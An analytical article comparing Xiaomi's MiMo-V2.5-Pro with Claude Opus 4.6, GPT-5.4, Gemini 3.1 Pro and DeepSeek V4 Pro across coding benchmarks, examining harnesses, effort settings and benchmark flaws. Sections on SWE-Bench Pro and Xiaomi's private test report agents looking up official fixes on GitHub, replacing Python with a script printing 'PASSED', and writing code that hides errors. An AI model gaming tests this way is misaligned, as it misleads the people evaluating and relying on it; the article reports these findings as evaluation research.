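# How Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored against Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models

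## What is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and which models was it compared with?

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a large language model released in April 2026 by Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household electronics. It has 1.02 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 42 billion of them for each token. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that companies charge by. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a context of one million tokens, so it can take in several long novels at once. Its input and output are text only, according to Alibaba Cloud's *mimo-v2.5-pro*; the smaller MiMo-V2.5 also takes images, audio and video. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further training without permission. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked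 it joint first among such open-weight models.

Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.5-Pro for jobs that run for hours, so it is designed to handle long inputs efficiently. Long inputs usually take a lot of memory and computation because a model has to relate each token to the ones before it. In 60 of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 70 layers, the model relates each token to only the last 128, while the other ten layers cover the whole input. According to the model card, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, this cuts memory use nearly sevenfold. Xiaomi first trained the model on 27 trillion tokens. It then made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, safety and tool use, and trained a single student model on its own attempts, using the specialists' feedback on each token.

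### Three releases in a week

*MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a page by the independent testing company Vals AI, gives the release date as 22 April 2026, while Xiaomi says public testing began on 23 April. Time zones probably explain the difference. The launch seems to have come at about 22:00 on 22 April, Beijing time, or soon after, since Xiaomi reset its subscribers' usage credits as of that hour. Xiaomi launched the model through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model on Xiaomi's servers. The weights were still "about to be" public. The launch notice named Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the competition.

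On 24 April, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger open-weight model. By the time Xiaomi published its own weights on Tuesday 28 April, comparisons included DeepSeek's model, and The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V2.5 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* begins its account of the results with it. Xiaomi's launch chart, which the AI news site The Decoder reproduced in its article on the release, shows only three rivals, all closed models. The full results table on Xiaomi's release page also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro at its maximum effort setting.

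### The April rivals

Three of those four April rivals are closed, meaning their makers keep the weights and sell access. The oldest is Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic called it its smartest model at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists its price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It is also the model Xiaomi was most clearly targeting, since the heading over Xiaomi's in-house coding results is about closing the gap to Opus 4.6.

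Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026). GPT-5.4 also has a much more expensive Pro variant, which is easy to confuse with the standard model when reading tables.

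Of the rivals in Xiaomi's April comparison, only DeepSeek V4 Pro has open weights. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token. It has over 50% more parameters than MiMo-V2.5-Pro in total, but only slightly more active per token. The April version was a preview. SemiAnalysis dates the final version to 13 August 2026, so an autumn table listing "DeepSeek V4 Pro" may refer to different weights from those in Xiaomi's comparison.

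By the end of April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models than the ones in Xiaomi's comparison. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, six days before MiMo-V2.5-Pro, according to *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (2026), a review that counts eight new flagship models between 12 and 30 April. Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, a day after MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so Xiaomi could not be expected to have tested it by then. But Xiaomi did add DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is newer than both, so lack of time does not fully explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are missing.

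The omission matters because the two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were strong. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from late April or soon after about another Chinese open-weight model, places both ahead of the leading open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's composite index. So a result "close to Opus 4.6" was close to a model that Anthropic had just replaced. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists three later releases: Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability score, ranked Opus 4.6 second among the models it tracked when Opus 4.6 was released, and now ranks it 37th of 240.

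### How such a comparison works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest kind, the tasks are questions with known answers, and the score is the share the model gets right. People have little to dispute about how to run such a test, apart from how to word the prompt and how long to let the model think.

Most of the tests Xiaomi relies on are more complicated because they treat the model as an agent. It works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a web service, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In one demonstration, Xiaomi's engineers connected MiMo-V2.5-Pro to a circuit simulator and asked for a voltage regulator that met six specifications at once. The model chose component sizes, ran the simulation, read the waveforms and changed the values, repeating this for about an hour until it had a working design.

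A model cannot run a simulator by itself. Software around it has to pass its commands along, return the results, supply instructions and manage what it remembers. This software is the harness, and in the circuit demonstration it was Claude Code, a product of Anthropic's. The full record of one attempt, with every model output and tool call, is a trajectory. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote a compiler for a Peking University course, the trajectory ran to 672 tool calls over 4.3 hours. (These demonstrations are not benchmarks. Each is a single task that Xiaomi picked, with no rival attempting the same thing.)

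The same model can score differently in different harnesses, because the harness sets which tools the model has and how long it can run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a deliberately minimal harness for coding tests, with a command line, a file editor, and limits of 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. Other developers also change the test itself. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes changes to a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The developers changed the prompt in two of the benchmark's three areas because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation too early, and in the third they adopted corrections that Anthropic had proposed. These changes seem sensible, but scores from before and after them are not strictly comparable.

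Even a change that sounds trivial can have a large effect on a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* explains in a footnote that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, gained more than nine percentage points on the same test of operating a desktop computer once OpenAI let it see screenshots at their original resolution.

The other setting that affects scores is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Each maker has its own scale. Claude Opus 4.6 has four levels (low, medium, high and max, with high as the default), GPT-5.4 goes up to one called xhigh, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has a mode without thinking plus High and Max. *DeepSeek-V4* reports DeepSeek's own tests of its model in all three modes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the Max mode got about five times as many right as the mode without thinking. Going from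 High to Max raised scores on the coding tests by one to five percentage points, and many of the gaps between rival models in DeepSeek's tables are no bigger. Comparing one model at its top setting with another at its default can therefore show a lead of that size even if the two models are equally capable, and readers can't tell unless the table states the settings.

### Where the numbers in a table come from

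A company that compares its model with a rival's can get the rival's results by testing that model through its API, copying the scores from the rival's announcement, or using a third party's measurements.

DeepSeek's main results table mixes scores from all of these sources. For two tests with inputs of up to a million tokens, DeepSeek ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself to keep the configuration the same for every model, and left GPT-5.4 blank because OpenAI's API failed to answer many of the requests. It evidently copied other scores, since its GPT-5.4 figures on six tests match those in OpenAI's announcement to the decimal, and separate runs of an agent would hardly ever match that closely. The table also includes ratings on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that Artificial Analysis runs. DeepSeek labels every model's effort level but does not mark where each score came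 from. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on a model called ROME, does mark this, with an asterisk on every score from an official report or a public leaderboard.

When Xiaomi runs a rival model itself, it can use the same harness for every model, but it knows its own model far better and has no incentive to find the settings that suit the rival. When it instead copies a developer-reported score, meaning one from the company that made the model, the score presumably shows the rival at its best, but the harness may be quite unlike the one Xiaomi used for its own model. OpenAI, for example, notes that it tested GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort unless otherwise stated, and in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from that of the public ChatGPT.

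Copying scores can also introduce mistakes. OpenAI published four figures on Humanity's Last Exam for this generation, covering the standard and Pro variants with and without tools, so it is possible to copy the wrong one. Figures can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections. One of them, made five days after the model's release, lowered a reported score by a tenth of a point. The change is harmless, but a table made before the correction would still show the old score.

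Third parties avoid most of this because they put every model through the same procedure and have no model of their own to promote. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2-Pro, in March, it listed the effort setting next to the names of GPT-5.4 and the Claude models. But a common procedure may not suit every model equally well.

Xiaomi says little about how it obtained the scores it compares with MiMo-V2.5-Pro's. The note under its results table defines a dash as "not evaluated" and says the DeepSeek V4 Pro numbers are at maximum effort. It does not give the effort settings for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, or the origin of their scores. The origin is fairly clear for two of the tests. MiMo Coding Bench is private to Xiaomi, so Xiaomi must have run the rivals on it. GDPval-AA has a public leaderboard at Artificial Analysis, which Xiaomi cites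 for its model's rank. For the public coding and reasoning tests, the closed rivals' scores could come from Xiaomi's own runs, other published results or a mixture, so small differences there may not be reliable.

The model card does not fill the gap. It describes one test in some detail, a long-context exercise for which Xiaomi applied corrections that Anthropic had described, but the comparison there is with Xiaomi's own previous model. The card's main table is about the base model, the raw version before the specialist training, and sets it against other companies' base models. (Xiaomi was more forthcoming later: *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its paper on the successor, has a section on evaluation settings.)

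Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, also lists scores beside the model card. A user proposed most of them as "community evaluation results". The listed scores for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, are identical to those Xiaomi's card gives for the base model. Treating them as scores for the finished MiMo-V2.5-Pro and comparing them with those in a rival's announcement would make it look much weaker than it is.

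## Does it match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at fixing real software?

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an agent can fix bugs and add features in existing software. MiMo-V2.5-Pro completed 57.2% of the tasks, according to Xiaomi figures that The Decoder published, and OpenAI reports 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 has two published scores, 53.4% and 57.3%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is almost four points above the lower score and about level with the higher one.

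### How SWE-Bench Pro works

Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, published the benchmark in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe making 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories. A repository holds a project's code and every past change to it, and each saved change is called a commit. The team looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together resolved an issue. The agent starts from the code at the earlier commit and has to write a change that does the same job as the developers' change.

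The team left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Commit messages rarely contain enough detail to work from, so people wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. Where the tests call a function by name, the task also gives that name, because a correct solution could otherwise fail for using a different one.

The agent never sees the tests that decide its grade. Some of them fail on the old code and pass on the developers' version, so they check whether the agent did what the task asked. Others pass on both versions and check whether the agent broke anything else in the program. The agent gets credit only if it passes all the tests of both kinds.

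Scale AI released 731 of the tasks, which come from 11 open-source repositories. It holds back another 858, from 12 other open-source repositories, so that it can later check whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones. The remaining 276 come from 18 private codebases that it bought from startups, and it publishes results on those but not the code. Startup code accounts for only about 15% of the benchmark, though some press coverage describes the whole benchmark as a test on startup codebases. Other companies can run only the public tasks, so Xiaomi's 57.2% presumably involves no startup code.

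Deng and colleagues also chose the repositories to limit contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's answers during training. The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The researchers expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but it is still on the public internet, so companies could train on it anyway. The startups' code is much less likely to have been in training data, and models did far worse on it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise code. Contamination of the public tasks could produce the same gap, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

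### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.6

The lower score for Opus 4.6, 53.4%, comes from Anthropic. The results summary in the Opus 4.6 system card has no SWE-Bench Pro figure, but Anthropic gave one when it launched Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 64.3% for Opus 4.7. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's launch page for another Chinese open-weight model, also lists 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and attributes it to official reports.

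*GLM-5.1*, a model card from Z.ai, lists the higher score, 57.3%, with no note on how Z.ai obtained it. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the same figure. The two tables also agree to the decimal on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so DeepSeek may have copied Z.ai's number, and the two should probably count as one measurement. Xiaomi seems to have used it too, since The Decoder's caption to Xiaomi's chart describes MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Opus 4.6 as "nearly even", which fits 57.3% but not 53.4%.

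Reasoning effort does not explain the difference, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both label their Opus scores, 53.4% and 57.3%, as max effort. Effort also has a fairly small effect on this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose only 3.3 points, from 52.1% without thinking to 55.4% at its maximum, which is less than the 3.9-point gap between the two Opus scores.

The harness is a more likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, reran several models in Terminus-2, a harness that gives a model a command line and no other tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 56.7% for Opus 4.6, which is 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure and close to Z.ai's. GPT-5.4 scored below the 57.7% that OpenAI reports, with 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by about four points in the two companies' own results but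 trails it by about six when CAIS runs both in Terminus-2.

Some models are much more sensitive to the harness than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open-weight models in three harnesses each, on a repaired version of the benchmark. Two models' scores varied by less than two points, and the third's varied by 7.5. A four-point difference for Opus 4.6 is well within that range.

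| Model | Score | Reported by | Stated setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | OpenAI | xhigh effort |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3% | *GLM-5.1*, *DeepSeek-V4* | max effort (*DeepSeek-V4* only) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 57.2% | Xiaomi | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | CAIS | Terminus-2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.4% | *DeepSeek-V4* | max effort |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.7% | CAIS | Codex, xhigh effort |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | Moonshot AI, from official reports | high effort |
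| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Anthropic, via The Decoder | max effort, according to Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | CAIS | Terminus-2, xhigh effort |

The more cautious reading is that MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Opus 4.6 are tied. Opus 4.6 has scored about 57% in two tests run outside Anthropic. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's four-point lead comes from comparing a score from Xiaomi's unknown harness with one from Anthropic's. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 (58.6%) and GLM-5.1 (58.4%), scored higher than MiMo-V2.5-Pro on this test, though their makers also measured these scores themselves.

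### What half a point is worth

Even with identical harnesses, small gaps on a test of this size mean little. The 731 public tasks are a sample of the software problems that could have been chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.8 percentage points for 57.2% of 731 tasks. The range within two standard errors of that score is roughly 53.5% to 61%, which includes every April rival's score in the table except the two lowest.

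GPT-5.4 leads MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 0.5 points, or about four tasks. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other failed can help show which is better. Nobody has published the number of such tasks, but if there were 150, GPT-5.4 would have solved 77 of them and MiMo-V2.5-Pro 73. If each of the 150 were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 80% of the time.

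The same calculation gives a different result for Anthropic's 53.4%, where the lead of 3.8 points is about 28 tasks, or 89 wins to 61. Coin flips would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, though a difference in harness easily could.

Moonshot AI averages its coding scores over ten runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the effect of which tasks were chosen. Xiaomi does not state how many runs its score comes from.

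### The older test, SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark before SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks come from the original SWE-bench, which in 2023 collected issues from 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. These 500 are much easier than the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and Deng and colleagues count 161 that need a change of only one or two lines.

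MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 78.9%, slightly below every April rival with a score. Anthropic reports 80.8% for Opus 4.6, averaged over 25 attempts at max effort, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists 80.6% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiMo-V2.5-Pro trails Opus 4.6 by nine or ten tasks, about one standard error. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 79%, which would erase that gap. Anthropic also raised Opus 4.6's score to 81.4% by adding a few lines to the prompt, telling the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first.

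GPT-5.4 has no score because OpenAI had stopped using the test, a decision it announced ten days before the model's release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

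That share applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of those honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and its rivals are all within about five points of that, so it is hard to tell them apart on this benchmark.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced parts of the official solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, recalled a four-line change and the exact wording of the programmer's comment above it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports simpler leaks in the same benchmark. Some issue texts state the fix, and some models found the developers'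 solution in the project's history and copied it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can inflate competitors' scores, especially those of open-weight models. OpenAI may well have had mixed motives, but its own GPT-5.2 was among the models that reproduced solutions from memory, and anyone can check the examples OpenAI published. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's scores don't fit the suggestion very well either. If leaked answers had helped it more than its rivals, it should do relatively better on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer SWE-Bench Pro. Instead, it trails Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Verified and beats both on Pro.

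### Broken and leaked tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. Anthropic has also found signs of memorization in both benchmarks. It reports in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7* that Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 without the suspect tasks.

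Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, found that 200 of these were broken. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

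Some of the flawed tests require details that the task never mentions, so correct work fails. Others check too little, so unfinished work passes. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 70%, so models must be passing a fair number of the broken ones. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 57.2% and its rivals' scores could therefore understate or overstate their ability, and there is no reason to think that the errors are the same size for every model.

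Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, replied in October 2026 with a repaired benchmark. OpenAI had called for new tasks written from scratch, but Dan's team thought the existing ones were worth saving. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The repaired and removed tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, more than double OpenAI's estimate, partly because about half of them had faults in the grading software or its environment.

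For the repairs, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution had to solve it using only the new text. One task was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test checked for "Sample". No model that Dan and colleagues tried had solved it. After the instruction was rewritten to mention dropping the ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

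They also found that agents could cheat. The software environment for a task sometimes contained the project's later history, including the fix, and an agent with internet access could look the fix up on GitHub, which hosts the projects. One leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The 114 lost tasks make up almost 16% of the benchmark, several times the gap between any two of the April models. The original grading was also easy to fool because it ran on the same virtual machine that the agent had just used. An agent could replace the Python program there with a script that printed "PASSED".

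CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub before testing Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 still scored 56.7%, so it does not need leaked answers to score about as well as Z.ai reported. Nobody has published a comparable check on MiMo-V2.5-Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a Chinese model for scientific work, mentions altering the official environment so that agents could not read the answers in the project's history. Xiaomi mentions no such step. This makes MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 57.2% less certain than the figure for Opus 4.6, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

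The repaired benchmark doesn't yet show whether MiMo-V2.5-Pro matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because Dan and colleagues tested only newer models and none of the five in Xiaomi's April table. The tasks may also now be too easy for a useful comparison, since Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%.

### Working in a terminal

Terminal-Bench 2.0, which researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Xiaomi reports 68.4% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, three points more than the 65.4% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.6. That difference is fewer than three tasks and is smaller than the standard error, which is almost five points.

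The harness matters even more here. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, and *GLM-5.1* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5% in the same harness. OpenAI reports 75.1% for GPT-5.4, which *GLM-5.1* attributes to Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, almost ten points less, when Moonshot AI reran it in Terminus-2. The GLM-5.1 model scores 63.5% in Terminus-2 and 69.0% in Claude Code.

Xiaomi does not name the harness behind its 68.4%. If it was Terminus-2, MiMo-V2.5-Pro is level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly ahead of the other two closed models. If it was Claude Code, which Xiaomi used for its circuit demonstration, a gain from the harness like GLM-5.1's would more than explain the lead over Opus 4.6. In either case, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores well below GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's own harness, which many of OpenAI's customers would use.

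Open-weight models do less well on TerminalBench Hard, a harder test of the same kind run by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports scores between 43% and 46% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for GPT-5.5. Xiaomi did not include GPT-5.5 in its comparison, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is the fairer model to compare against. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was a tenth of a point behind Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and is at least eight points behind it on TerminalBench Hard.

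A generous harness at Xiaomi could explain some of that change, but probably not most of it. The gap also widened for Kimi K2.6, which was only 1.8 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when both used the same harness, Terminus-2, but is at least eight points behind on TerminalBench Hard. Task difficulty is the likelier cause. When every model can solve most of the tasks, their scores are close, and only the remaining tasks separate them. Dan and colleagues found an extreme case in their repaired benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on 591 tasks. On the 51 hardest, GPT-6-Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30.

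## What does Xiaomi's private coding test add?

Xiaomi also has its own private coding test, MiMo Coding Bench. According to Xiaomi figures reported by The Decoder in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.8. The Decoder gives no score for GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiMo-V2.5-Pro therefore trails Opus 4.6 by 3.4 points on the one coding test that Xiaomi fully controls, although the two are about level on SWE-Bench Pro. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 was the better coding model. It is weaker evidence of the size of the gap, and weaker still of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

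### What Xiaomi has published about the test

In its two-sentence description of the suite, Xiaomi says models work inside agent harnesses such as Claude Code, on tasks that include understanding a repository, building a project, reviewing code, planning, software engineering and "structured artifact generation". It does not explain the last term, which could mean anything from configuration files to formatted reports.

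This is a wider range of work than SWE-Bench Pro covers, where every task is a change to an existing program. Developers also ask agents to explain unfamiliar code or check a colleague's changes, and a model that fixes bugs well may be mediocre at those tasks.

The wider range makes grading harder, though. Hidden tests can check whether a bug fix works, but not whether a plan is sensible. A person or another model has to judge that, and Xiaomi does not say which it used. It also does not say how it combined the different task types into one score, so 73.7 could be the percentage of tasks passed or an average mark.

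It also doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be luck. If the suite had 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score would be 4.4 points, which is more than the model's gap to Opus 4.6. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

The smaller MiMo-V2.5 scored 71.8, according to LLM Stats' *MiMo Coding Bench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. That is 1.9 points below the Pro model, and Xiaomi describes it as "matching" MiMo-V2.5-Pro at half the cost. By that rough standard, a loss of 3.4 points is not large. But MiMo-V2.5 has less than a third of the Pro model's parameters, so the close scores may also mean that this test does little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Xiaomi says the smaller model does well on "everyday coding tasks", which fits that explanation.

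LLM Stats lists only the two Xiaomi models on MiMo Coding Bench, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro appears there as the leader, even though Xiaomi's own figures put it behind Opus 4.6. The site labels both scores as self-reported and neither as verified.

### What a private test can show

A model can't have memorized the answer to an unpublished task, and it can't look the answer up. Xiaomi has seen agents look up published fixes instead of working out their own, and its paper *MiMo-V2.6* gives examples. One agent had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, and installed a newer release to read the corrected code. Another, working on the plotting library Matplotlib, downloaded the latest version for the same purpose.

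Neither trick would work on a task built from unpublished code. But Xiaomi does not say where the code in MiMo Coding Bench comes from. If it wrote new tasks around open-source projects, the code could still have been in any model's training data, even though the instructions were private.

Answers can also leak from inside the test environment. When Xiaomi prepared training tasks for MiMo-V2.6, it found that building a project with the official fix in place could leave behind files that revealed the fix. It then had a "hack agent" search the environments for leaks and other weaknesses. The agent kept finding new ones after each round of cleaning, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no more. The paper describes this process only for training tasks, so it is unclear whether Xiaomi also applied it to its private coding benchmark.

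The other advantage of a private test is that a company can base it on its own employees' work. To train MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi collected real employee requests for new features, debugging, reorganizing code and routine maintenance. These included "vibe coding", in which someone describes what they want and leaves most of the programming to the model. A benchmark made from such requests could be closer to ordinary use than one made from the commit history of open-source projects. Xiaomi does not say it built MiMo Coding Bench this way, but it presents the result as a sign of a better experience in real-world coding.

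Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble for whoever has to maintain it, so there is also good reason to grade its quality. Audits in the MiMo-V2.6 paper compared models trained with and without a grader that examined the quality of their solutions. Without the grader, models under pressure to pass more tests increasingly wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks on its input. A private suite with careful grading could catch such code, but nobody outside Xiaomi can tell whether MiMo Coding Bench does.

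### What outsiders cannot check

Only Xiaomi, which is promoting its own model, can see the tasks. It could train the model directly on them without outsiders knowing. There is no evidence that it did, and a competent team would have little reason to, since doing so would ruin a test it needs for its own decisions.

A subtler kind of tuning, which involves no cheating, is much more likely. Engineers tend to write tests for the problems they notice, then work on the model until those problems go away. After a few rounds, the suite contains many tasks that the company has already worked on and its rivals have never seen.

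Training data can have the same effect. If Xiaomi's benchmark resembles its employees' requests, and its models train on other requests from the same employees, the training prepares them for that style of work even if no task appears in both sets. Anthropic and Google can't train their models on those requests. The paper documents training on employees' requests only for MiMo-V2.6, so this may not apply to MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

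Outsiders also can't check MiMo Coding Bench for faulty tasks. OpenAI and Scale AI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because they had access to them. Xiaomi checks its training tasks in a similar way. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent looks for correct solutions that failed and wrong ones that passed. If Xiaomi checked MiMo Coding Bench equally carefully, the benchmark may well have fewer faulty tasks than SWE-Bench Pro, but Xiaomi has not reported doing so.

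Some of this secrecy is unnecessary, because Xiaomi could publish how many tasks there are and how it made them without revealing the answers. Scale AI has done this for SWE-Bench Pro, which it also keeps partly private.

The harness is also unknown, and it affected scores when Xiaomi ran the same MiMo model in Claude Code and in its own harness, MiMo Code. Moving from Claude Code to MiMo Code raised the model's score from 57% to 62% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 68% to 73% on Terminal-Bench 2. Xiaomi used these figures to promote MiMo Code, so the five-point advantage may be overstated.

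The two Claude Code results match MiMo-V2.5-Pro's April scores, 57.2% and 68.4%, after rounding. If Xiaomi used MiMo-V2.5-Pro for those results, the April scores probably came from Claude Code as well. In that case, the harness could explain the model's lead over Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

On MiMo Coding Bench, the choice of harness may have favoured Opus 4.6. Anthropic makes both Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, and presumably develops them to work well together. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have used another company's software. This may have put Gemini at a greater disadvantage, because Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro's predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro, across many harnesses. A harness effect of five points would be enough to erase Opus 4.6's lead over MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and most of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

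### How much does it help that a rival came first?

Xiaomi's private coding test adds a little evidence. Most biases in a company's own test should favour its own model, so the finding that Opus 4.6 was ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro is more believable than a Xiaomi win would have been. Xiaomi could have left the test out of its announcement, or changed the mix of tasks until its model won. If it did adjust the tasks in its model's favour, Opus 4.6 still came out ahead. The main reason for doubt is that Claude Code may have given Opus 4.6 an advantage.

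But second place was also good publicity. Xiaomi presented the result as "closing the gap to Opus 4.6", with the message that developers could get nearly the same quality for less money. A narrow loss to a famous model supports that message almost as well as a win, and is easier to believe. A 15-point loss would have been worse publicity, and so more convincing.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 5.9-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro favors Xiaomi, and Xiaomi's admission that its model lost to Opus 4.6 doesn't confirm that lead. MiMo-V2.5-Pro also leads Gemini by three points on SWE-Bench Pro, so the order is plausible, but we have only Xiaomi's word for the larger margin.

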